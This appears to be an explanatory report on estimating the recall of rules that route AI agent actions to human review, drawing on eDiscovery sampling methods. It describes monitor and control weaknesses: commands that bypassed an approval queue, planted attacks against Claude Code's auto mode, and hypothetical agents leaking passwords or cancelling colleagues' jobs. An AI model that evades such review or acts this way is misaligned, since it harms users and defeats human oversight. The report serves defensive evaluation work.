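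Even honest experts disagree a great deal about which documents are relevant. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) collects measurements of overlap, the number of documents that two people both call relevant divided by the number that at least one of them does. In earlier studies, overlap between professional reviewers ranged from 0.158 to 0.350. One archivist who judged the same documents twice had an overlap of 0.602 to 0.806 between the two rounds, far below the near-perfect consistency of Blair and Maron's lawyers.

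A little of this disagreement can distort an elusion estimate, because irrelevant documents vastly outnumber relevant ones in the null set. Suppose the expert in the first example also labelled 1% of the irrelevant documents as relevant. The sample would appear to contain 48 relevant documents instead of 24, and estimated recall would fall from 75% to 60%. An expert who was slightly too strict would raise estimated recall instead. The interval of 67% to 82% accounts for random sampling error but not for these labelling mistakes.

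### What courts have accepted

American courts have allowed technology-assisted review for more than a decade. Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) cites decisions from 2012 and 2015. No general rule sets a minimum recall, though Gilbert's order comes close. It calls an estimate of around 70% to 80% "consistent with" an adequate review when an expert judges the sample blind. But it adds that a higher or lower figure doesn't by itself prove whether a review was adequate, because that also depends on what was missed. Missing nine thousand near-copies of documents that the other side already has would matter less than missing one important new letter.

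Other courts have used elusion directly. According to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026), a July order in James v. Cerebras requires sampling the null set at a 95% confidence level and allows at most 3% elusion. In the example above, a review could meet that limit while missing 27,000 relevant documents, with recall at 50%, so the limit means little without the number of relevant documents found.

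In Schulte v. LinkedIn, also in 2026, the court refused to make LinkedIn disclose elusion estimates or the number of its reviewers. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) explains that LinkedIn had already met the disclosure terms in the case and the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency. The court also let LinkedIn narrow the collection with search terms before using the review software, because running everything through the software would have cost too much for what it was likely to add. Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* describes courts as split on how much a party must reveal about its process.

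An opponent who must point to a deficiency will struggle to do so without seeing the null set. In another lawsuit, *City of Rockford et al. v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc. et al*, the defendants offered to discuss more search terms if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that categories of documents were missing, but the plaintiffs asked for a random sample instead. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study knew their case thoroughly and would not have believed that any categories were missing.

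### Reviews by language models

In Schulte, the court treated LinkedIn's language-model tool, Relativity aiR, as "a form of technology-assisted review". DLA Piper (2026) reads that phrase as treating such tools like the older ones. The same sampling test works on language-model tools because it requires only the list of documents the tool set aside.

The most prominent recent result comes from the law firm Redgrave, which ran two reviews of the same 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. Cameron predicted in June, in *Gen AI TAR*, that the results would soon be on every vendor's slides. The language model found 88% of the relevant documents (95% interval 78% to 94%), while a team of 24 reviewers using an older active-learning tool found 64% (52% to 75%). Both figures are estimates from a random sample of 1,000 documents, of which an expert judged 73 relevant.

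Cormack and Grossman reanalysed the data and found that the older tool's figure counted a document as found only if a reviewer also called it relevant, while the language model's figure involved no reviewer. When both are measured the same way, the language model no longer scores higher.

| | Software alone | Software, then reviewers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Older active-learning tool | 97.2% | 64.4% |
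| Language model | 87.7% | 59.5% |

The headline figure of 64% is therefore a poor measure of the routing rule. The older tool passed on nearly everything the expert wanted, and the reviewers then rejected about a third of it. Their overlap with the expert was 0.322, near the top of the range for professional reviewers, so much of the apparent loss could come from a different view of what counted as relevant rather than from carelessness.

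The older tool reached 97.2% recall by sending reviewers 34,409 documents, or 76% of the collection. A random 76% would have caught about 76% of the relevant ones. The language model's precision of 28.6% implies that it flagged only about 22% of the collection, which is an advantage if people have to read whatever the software flags. Cormack and Grossman answer that another older method, trained on 2,000 labelled documents, roughly matched the language model and runs quickly and cheaply on ordinary computers. They published that method themselves, so they have a stake in the comparison. They couldn't compare the two on cost because the language model's pricing was too opaque. The language model also offered only two usable cut-offs, one strict and one lenient, and reached 88% recall only with the lenient one.

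An earlier comparison reported better results for the language model, but they are harder to interpret. In *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, Keeling, Mangum and colleagues ran the same tool on 1,600 documents from a company's past legal matter and report 89% recall and 85% precision. They scored the tool against human reviewers' earlier decisions, so these figures measure agreement with people whose own recall is unknown.

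### When a few thousand documents are enough

The method works in these cases because relevant documents are fairly common. They made up 7.3% of Redgrave's collection, so a sample of 1,000 was enough to compare two tools. In the example with 1% elusion, a sample of 2,400 documents contained 24 relevant ones, which was enough to give a usable but rather wide interval.

Now suppose relevant documents were a hundred times rarer. The review finds 270 and misses 90 among the 900,000 it sets aside. Recall is still 75%, but a sample of 2,400 has a 79% chance of containing no relevant documents. If it contained none, the lawyers could say with 95% confidence only that they had missed fewer than about 1,100, so recall could be anywhere from 19% to 100%. To expect 24 relevant documents in the sample again, they would have to read 240,000.

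## How a firm can measure the recall of an agent routing rule

Harmful agent actions are usually rare, so a company measuring its routing rule's recall faces the harder version of the lawyers' problem. In the earlier invented example, the rule sent 2,000 of 100,000 actions to reviewers. Those 2,000 included 80 of the 100 harmful actions, and the other 20 were among the 98,000 unrouted ones, so the recall was 80%. The company doesn't know these three counts of harmful actions and has to estimate them.

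### What the review queue can't show

The review queue holds only the actions that the rule sent to it, so analyzing the queue can't reveal how many harmful actions the rule missed. *Post-Audit Mirage* (2026), a paper on checking agents from stored records, argues more generally that if two different situations would leave identical records, an auditor who has only the records can't tell them apart. The paper's monitoring program therefore reports that it can't reach a decision when it has no observations from a group it must judge. A firm that has only the queue needs new evidence about the actions that the rule didn't send to review.

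The reviewers' decisions are also poor labels for the actions they did see, because an approval doesn't show that an action was harmless. Reviewers with a 90% catch rate would stop 72 of the 80 harmful actions in the queue and approve the other 8. Suppose the company knew that the rule had missed another 20 harmful actions. If it counted only the 72 stopped actions as harmful in the queue, it would put recall at 72/92, or 78%, close to the true 80%. But reviewers who caught only 13.6%, like Anthropic's paid testers, would stop about 11, and the same calculation would give 35%, even though the rule's true recall would still be 80%.

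For similar reasons, Jarmak warns against using approvals as a measure of outcomes. A reviewer may approve a restart command that runs without an error but never restores the service. A merged code change may fail in production an hour later.

### Who should label the actions

Independent labels have to come from people outside the review queue. These people should also have more time than the reviewers, or they will probably make the same mistakes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends judging past cases with enough time and resources to establish the right answer, then comparing that answer with what reviewers decided under their normal workload.

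Labellers also need more context. A reviewer who sees only a command to cancel job 8841 can't tell whose job it was. A labeller should be able to look up the owner, read the user's full request and see what happened afterwards.

Reviewers shouldn't know what the rule decided, so the company can shuffle routed and unrouted actions into one batch and remove the scores and verdicts. The court order in the chicken-price case required a similar process for documents.

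Even careful outsiders may disagree, as the moderate agreement on Turan's 125 actions suggests. Jarmak advises having experts label the same cases separately against written criteria, discuss the cases they disagree on, revise the criteria, and then label new cases. In one study Jarmak cites, six annotators repeated this until their kappa reached 0.88. The company should keep each person's original label as well as the agreed one, so it can later see how much the result depends on whose judgement it used.

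Percentage agreement is misleading here. If two labellers each call 90 of 100 cases acceptable and disagree on 10, they agree 90% of the time, but Jarmak calculates a kappa of only about 0.44. If one action in a thousand is harmful, two people who called every action harmless without looking would agree on every case.

Wrongly marking harmless actions as harmful distorts the estimate even more here than in the document review example. If a labeller did this to 1% of 3,000 unrouted actions, estimated recall would be about 8% instead of 80%. A second person therefore has to check every action that the labeller marks as harmful. There will be few of these, so the check takes little time.

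That second check misses harmful actions that the first labeller labelled harmless. To estimate how many there are, the company can mix known harmful cases into the batch. If labellers recognise 45 of 50, they probably miss about a tenth of the other harmful actions too, provided those are no harder to spot.

### A random sample of unrouted actions

The most direct way to estimate the misses is to label a random sample of the unrouted actions, as lawyers do with the null set. Tang, Blasingame and colleagues (2026), in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias*, describe the method for hospital records, using an algorithm that searches a group of 3,336 patients for those whose breast cancer has returned. Clinicians read the chart of every patient the algorithm flagged and of a random sample of the rest. If they read one unflagged chart in ten, each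 miss they find counts as ten. For a routing rule, this gives the same recall formula that lawyers use with elusion.

Scaling the sample result up to all unrouted actions can change the recall estimate substantially. Suppose labellers find the 80 harmful actions in the queue and one more in a sample of 3,000 unrouted actions. If the firm pooled the labelled cases, it would report a recall of 80/81, or 99%. But the sample covers only about 3% of the unrouted actions, so the one miss represents about 33, and the estimated recall is 71%. Tang and colleagues call the error of pooling partial verification bias. It arises when people check most of the flagged cases but few of the others, then analyse the checked cases as if they were the whole population.

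Even with the right formula, 3,000 labels give little information about the recall of the invented company's rule. The sample would contain 0.6 harmful actions on average, and the possible estimates differ widely.

| Harmful actions in the sample | Chance of this result | Estimated misses | Estimated recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 54% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 34% | 33 | 71% |
| 2 or more | 12% | 65 or more | 55% or less |

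No result gives the true figure of 80%. The most likely one suggests a perfect rule.

A company that finds no harmful actions in a random sample of unrouted actions should report how many the rule could still have missed. If the sample has n actions, the true harmful share could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For a sample of 3,000, that is 0.1%, or about 98 of the 98,000 unrouted actions. If the rule had missed 98, it would have caught 80 of 178 harmful actions, a recall of 45%. So finding no harmful actions in a sample of 3,000 does not rule out that the rule misses more than half of them.

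At five minutes per action, those 3,000 labels would take 250 hours, and labelling the 2,000 routed actions would take another 167. Labellers would have to read half of the unrouted actions to find, on average, even ten of the 20 misses.

The company can also build up the sample over time. If its traffic stayed the same and it labelled 3,000 unrouted actions a month, it would find about seven harmful ones in a year. It would then estimate about 19 misses a month, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 39, which puts recall between 67% and 91%. This estimate is useful, but it assumes that the agents, their work and the rule all stayed the same for a year. Jarmak notes that a record collected under one version of a model or its surrounding software describes only that version.

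### Splitting the sample by risk score

If the rule produces a risk score, the company can sample a larger share of the high-scoring unrouted actions, where misses are more likely. Suppose 16 of the 20 missed actions are among the 8,000 unrouted actions with the highest scores, and the other 4 are among the remaining 90,000. The company still labels 3,000 actions, but takes 2,000 from the first group and 1,000 from the second.

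The first sample covers a quarter of its group, so it would contain about four of the 16 harmful actions. Multiplying by four gives an estimate of 16, with a 95% interval of about 6 to 37. The sample also gives the company examples of harmful actions that its rule missed, which a simple random sample would probably not have done.

The second sample would almost certainly contain nothing harmful, so the company would estimate zero misses in that group. Its estimated recall would then be 80/96, or 83%, which is close to the truth. But 1,000 clean labels from 90,000 actions are also consistent with about 270 misses. With 270 misses there and 16 in the first group, recall would be only 22%. Moving labels to the riskier actions has improved the company's best estimate but made it harder to rule out low recall.

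Neyman allocation is a compromise that divides the labels in proportion to each group's size multiplied by how much the outcome varies within it. Here it would put about 1,900 of the 3,000 labels in the larger, safer group, because each miss found there represents many actions. The estimated number of misses would typically be off by about 17, compared with 20 for the first split and 25 for a simple random sample. All three estimates are imprecise, since the true number is 20.

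The company doesn't know in advance where the misses are, so it would have to start with a pilot. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, a second round of labels guided by the pilot reduced the error when misses were concentrated in some risk groups, but helped little when the score was a weak guide. A small pilot can also mislead. If it finds no misses in the low-scoring group, the estimated variation there is zero, and the formula assigns the group no more labels.

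*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) shows how a pilot can direct later labeling. It compared a language model's labels of LinkedIn records with those of people who read the records blind. The first 350 audited records contained 62 misses and 8 false positives, and the paper's diagnostic sent the next round of labels to records the model had not flagged. In simulated data where errors were random and false positives more common, a larger pilot directed labels to flagged records instead. The diagnostic looks for the errors that most distort a statistical analysis, whereas a company measuring recall always needs to label some of the actions its rule did not route to review.

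Jarmak adds that a sample chosen this way has to be weighted to match the real mix of cases before anyone quotes an overall rate. In the invented example, labellers would have found 4 harmful actions in 3,000, or 0.13%, but the real share among unrouted actions is 0.02%.

A company can also shrink the low-risk group by arguing that some actions can't cause harm. If 60,000 of the 90,000 actions came from a tool that can only display the time or list a fixed menu, nobody needs to sample them, and 1,000 clean labels from the other 30,000 would allow only about 90 misses. The argument has to be sound. It would fail for a tool that reads files, because an agent that reads a password file can reveal its contents in its next message.

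### Seeded cases

A company can plant harmful actions instead of searching for rare real ones. It knows how many it planted, so it can count directly how many the routing rule misses. Where it plants them determines what the result measures.

If the company puts 100 seeded cases directly into the approval queue and reviewers stop 70, the reviewer catch rate is 70%. This test doesn't measure the rule's recall, because the cases bypass the rule. If the company instead inserts the cases before the rule is applied, the rule might send 60 to reviewers, who might stop 42. The rule's recall is then 60%, the reviewer catch rate is 70%, and the end-to-end catch rate is 42%.

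*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends the first kind of test, in which a company adds synthetic failures, known bad outputs or replays of near misses to the approval stream. Anthropic's tester study also used this kind of test. It was safe because the researchers changed only the text on the screen, so approving the command ran nothing dangerous. Seeding before the rule takes more care, because the company has to let the planted action pass through the rule and any review, then stop it just before it runs.

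The seed should enter the system at the same point as an agent's real actions. Jarmak built an approval queue for decisions that an agent wasn't allowed to make, and an audit later found ways around it. Some scripts continued when a required component was missing, and some commands ran without the check that the queue was supposed to enforce. A test that fed examples directly to the rule would have missed these faults, because the rule may work perfectly on every action it receives even if others bypass it.

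A perfect score on seeded cases doesn't establish that recall is perfect. In *Point-in-Time Audit Before Alpha* (2026), a program that checks financial trading data for improper use of later information caught all 40 planted violations, but the lower bound of the 95% interval for its recall was 91%. For any one kind of violation, with only eight planted cases, the lower bound was 68%. The planted violations also came from templates that matched the program's known rules, so the test didn't measure how well the program would catch kinds of violations its designers hadn't considered.

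A company also needs harmless versions of its seeded cases, because a rule that flags everything catches every seed. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested language models that grade the work of other agents. The test included 200 faults that changed an agent's steps but not its final reply. A judge that read only the outcome flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type. It can't have detected any of them, because it received exactly the same text for the faulty run as for the matching clean run. It flagged certain replies, such as some full-price refunds, whether or not the run contained a fault. A judge that also read the steps flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 clean runs.

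A matched pair for testing a routing rule might be two commands that each delete a branch, one the user's and the other a colleague's. If the rule sends both commands to a person, it may only be matching the word "delete". Routing the harmful deletion still counts toward the rule's recall, but the pair shows that the rule will also fill the review queue with harmless deletions.

Seeded cases measure recall only on the kinds of harm that someone thought to seed. Suppose a company plants password leaks and deleted databases, and the rule catches 95% of them. If its agents mostly do harm by cancelling colleagues' computing jobs, the 95% is almost irrelevant. Anthropic similarly warns against treating the 7% miss rate in Apollo Research's tests as the miss rate on real traffic, because Apollo designed its planted attacks to find weaknesses, and they were more malicious than anything Claude would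 do unprompted.

Each seed also becomes less useful as a test once engineers have used it to improve the rule, so attacks like those that Apollo withheld from Anthropic are more informative. Jarmak points out that holding back individual examples isn't enough if the development set contains close variants of them. If a company tunes its rule on one planted password leak and tests it on another with a different file name, the test largely measures whether the rule can catch the leak it was tuned on.

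### Estimating the total from two detectors

If a company already has a second way to find harmful actions, such as a nightly scan of its activity logs by a larger model, it can estimate the total number of harmful actions from how much the scan's findings overlap with the routing rule's. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. They mark and release some fish, then check what share of a later catch is marked.

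If the first detector finds A harmful actions, the second finds B, and both find M of the same ones, then

estimated total = A × B / M

The first detector's estimated recall is M / B, the share of the second detector's finds that the first also caught. This estimate is right only if the harmful actions the second detector finds are typical of harmful actions in general.

The tester study offers a rare chance to check the method, because the researchers knew the true total. Testers stopped 143 of the planted commands, the classifier blocked 937, and both caught 137. The estimated total is

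143 × 937 / 137 = 978

but there were 1,053. Together, the testers and the classifier had caught 943 different commands, so the method implies that 35 got past both. The real number was 110.

The classifier's estimated recall is 137/143, or 96%, compared with a true recall of 89%. The estimate is too high because the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, so the commands the testers noticed were easier than average for the classifier to catch.

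The same thing is likely to happen with most pairs of detectors, because both will catch the obvious dangers. The result is then best read as an upper limit on recall. A company can reduce the problem by choosing a second detector that works differently from the rule. For instance, if the rule reads proposed commands, the second detector could check afterwards for missing files or unexpected permission changes. The overlap still can't reveal harm that neither can detect.

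Small samples add to the uncertainty. If the nightly scan found ten harmful actions and the rule had sent eight of them to human review, estimated recall would be 80%, but the 95% interval would run from about 44% to 97%. People also have to confirm that each action is harmful before the firm counts it. Otherwise, one detector's false alarms will be counted as the other's misses.

Comparing detectors can still reveal a serious weakness. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a system whose components judged 107 agent sessions. At least one component flagged 55 of them, but the one that monitors how the agent carried out its work flagged only 6. On its own, it would have missed 89% of the sessions that the whole system flagged. That percentage isn't a true false-negative rate, because it treats every flag as correct and leaves out problems that no component flagged, but it is enough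 to show that a company shouldn't rely on that component alone.

### Tracing recorded harm back to the routing decision

When a customer complains or a service fails, a company can look for the action responsible and check whether the rule sent it to a person. Meta's incident records allow the same check for code changes. In both cases, the incidents leave out any harm that reviewers prevented. Suppose half of the harmful actions that run in the invented example eventually come to light. The company would learn of 10 of the 20 unrouted ones and 4 of the 8 that reviewers approved. From these 14 incidents alone, it would estimate recall at 4/14, or 29%. Adding the 72 that reviewers stopped raises the estimate to 76/86, or 88%. True recall is 80%, and the second estimate is too high because the company knows about every harmful action that reviewers stopped but only half of those that ran.

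Some harm takes months to appear. If an agent publishes an access key in March, a thief may not use it until autumn. The recall for March will therefore look better in April than in December, and by December the company may have replaced the rule. To compare months, the company can measure the recall for each one after the same waiting period, such as 180 days.

Investigators may also struggle to find the action that caused the harm. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes three reasons this can happen when several agents work together. The logs may be incomplete, they may be complete but leave the decisive step unclear, or there may be no decisive step because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. In the last case, there is no single harmful action for the rule to miss, so a company would do better to count whole tasks instead of individual actions.

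The company also has to record every routing decision, including decisions to let an action run, along with the version of the rule that made each one. Without these records, an investigator can find a harmful command but can't tell whether anyone reviewed it.

Major failures are the most likely to be reported. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* says that data on real agent failures remains scarce, partly because companies worry about their reputations, and that the subtler failures they discover internally rarely become public. Repeated requests could help a company find failures that nobody reported. In *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, the user's next message repeated the request after 51.5% of failed turns, compared with 12.6% of successful ones. But a user won't repeat a request if the agent did the job and damaged something else without the user noticing.

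### Choosing a method

The methods fail in different ways, so a company can learn more from two or three of them than from a larger version of one.

| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' own records | Length of the queue and how often reviewers say no | Recall |
| Independent labels on the queue | Precision and the reviewer catch rate | How many harmful actions the rule missed |
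| Testing just below a threshold | Whether a small change in the threshold would find more harm | Harm far below the threshold or in a coverage gap |
| Random sample of unrouted actions | Recall on all recorded actions, with an honest interval | A precise figure when harm is rare |
| Sample split by risk score | Examples of misses and a better estimate if the score is informative | Whether the large low-scoring group is safe, unless that sample is large too |
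| Seeded cases in the queue | Reviewer catch rate on known kinds of harm | Anything about the rule |
| Seeded cases before the rule | Recall and reviewer catch rate on known kinds of harm | Recall on kinds of harm that nobody seeded |
| Overlap of two detectors | A rough total, usually too low | Harm that neither detector can find |
| Tracing recorded harm | Real misses that had consequences | Recent, unnoticed or unreported harm |

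A small company might begin by listing every type of action its agents can take and checking which ones the rule examines. This takes little work and can reveal a coverage gap without sampling. The company could then plant test cases upstream of the rule whenever the rule or the agent changes, because these tests produce results within days. A continuing random sample of the actions the rule did not send to review would show whether the planted cases missed a common kind of harm.

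### What to publish

A recall figure is hard to interpret without its denominator. "The rule caught 95%" could mean 95% of all harmful actions, of those that reached the rule, or of those planted as tests. The firm should also state which agents and tasks the figure covers, which actions it leaves out, how the firm defined harm, and who applied the definition.

The invented company could report its split sample as follows. In March, its agents took 100,000 actions in its code and cloud systems. Two people who don't work in the review queue labelled all 2,000 routed actions and 3,000 of the unrouted actions. From these labels, they estimate that version 12 of the rule routed 83% of harmful actions to review, but they can't rule out a recall as low as about 20%. The second number is probably more useful to a reader, because it shows how little the audit established about the low-scoring actions.

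The date and version matter because these systems change quickly. In Anthropic's comparison of prompt-injection attacks, Trajectory Labs used Claude Code 2.1.205 and Codex 0.144.5, the latest public versions on 17 July 2026. By the time Anthropic published the comparison in August, OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review, and Anthropic noted that the update could change the results.

A company has good reason to keep the missed cases private, since they would show an attacker which actions avoid human review. It can still publish how many there were and let an outside evaluator inspect the cases.

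### Who can require or carry out the checks

European law requires human oversight of some AI systems but barely specifies which outputs a person must see. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The duty applies from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, these fields include employment, education and access to essential services. The duty applies from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. National Law Review (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the first of these dates from August 2026. An agent that ranks job applicants could fall under the duty, but one that only edits a company's own software usually wouldn't.

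For certain biometric systems that identify people from a distance, *Article 14* forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Reviewers therefore see every match that leads to action, but they don't see wanted people whom the system fails to match. The requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. For other high-risk systems, the article sets no minimum recall and doesn't specify which outputs must go to review.

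*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor of Illinois signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, and that it is the first state law to require large AI developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The audit requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

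These audits concern much larger dangers than most routing rules deal with. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the bill as requiring each large developer to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, including risk from its own internal use of its models. In the bill text from the Illinois General Assembly, a catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An agent that wiped one customer's database would fall far short of that. LegiScan's summary doesn't mention which agent actions a person must review, or any duty to promise a certain recall. If a developer did make such a promise in its framework, an auditor would presumably have to check it.

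Outside evaluators can test a rule without waiting for a law. Ji and colleagues found the coverage gap in Claude Code's auto mode by running the product on their own tasks, and Apollo planted attacks in real coding sessions at Anthropic's request. Neither test randomly sampled the actions auto mode allowed in ordinary use. To do that, an evaluator would need the company's logs, permission to read what its users were doing, and time to label thousands of harmless actions.
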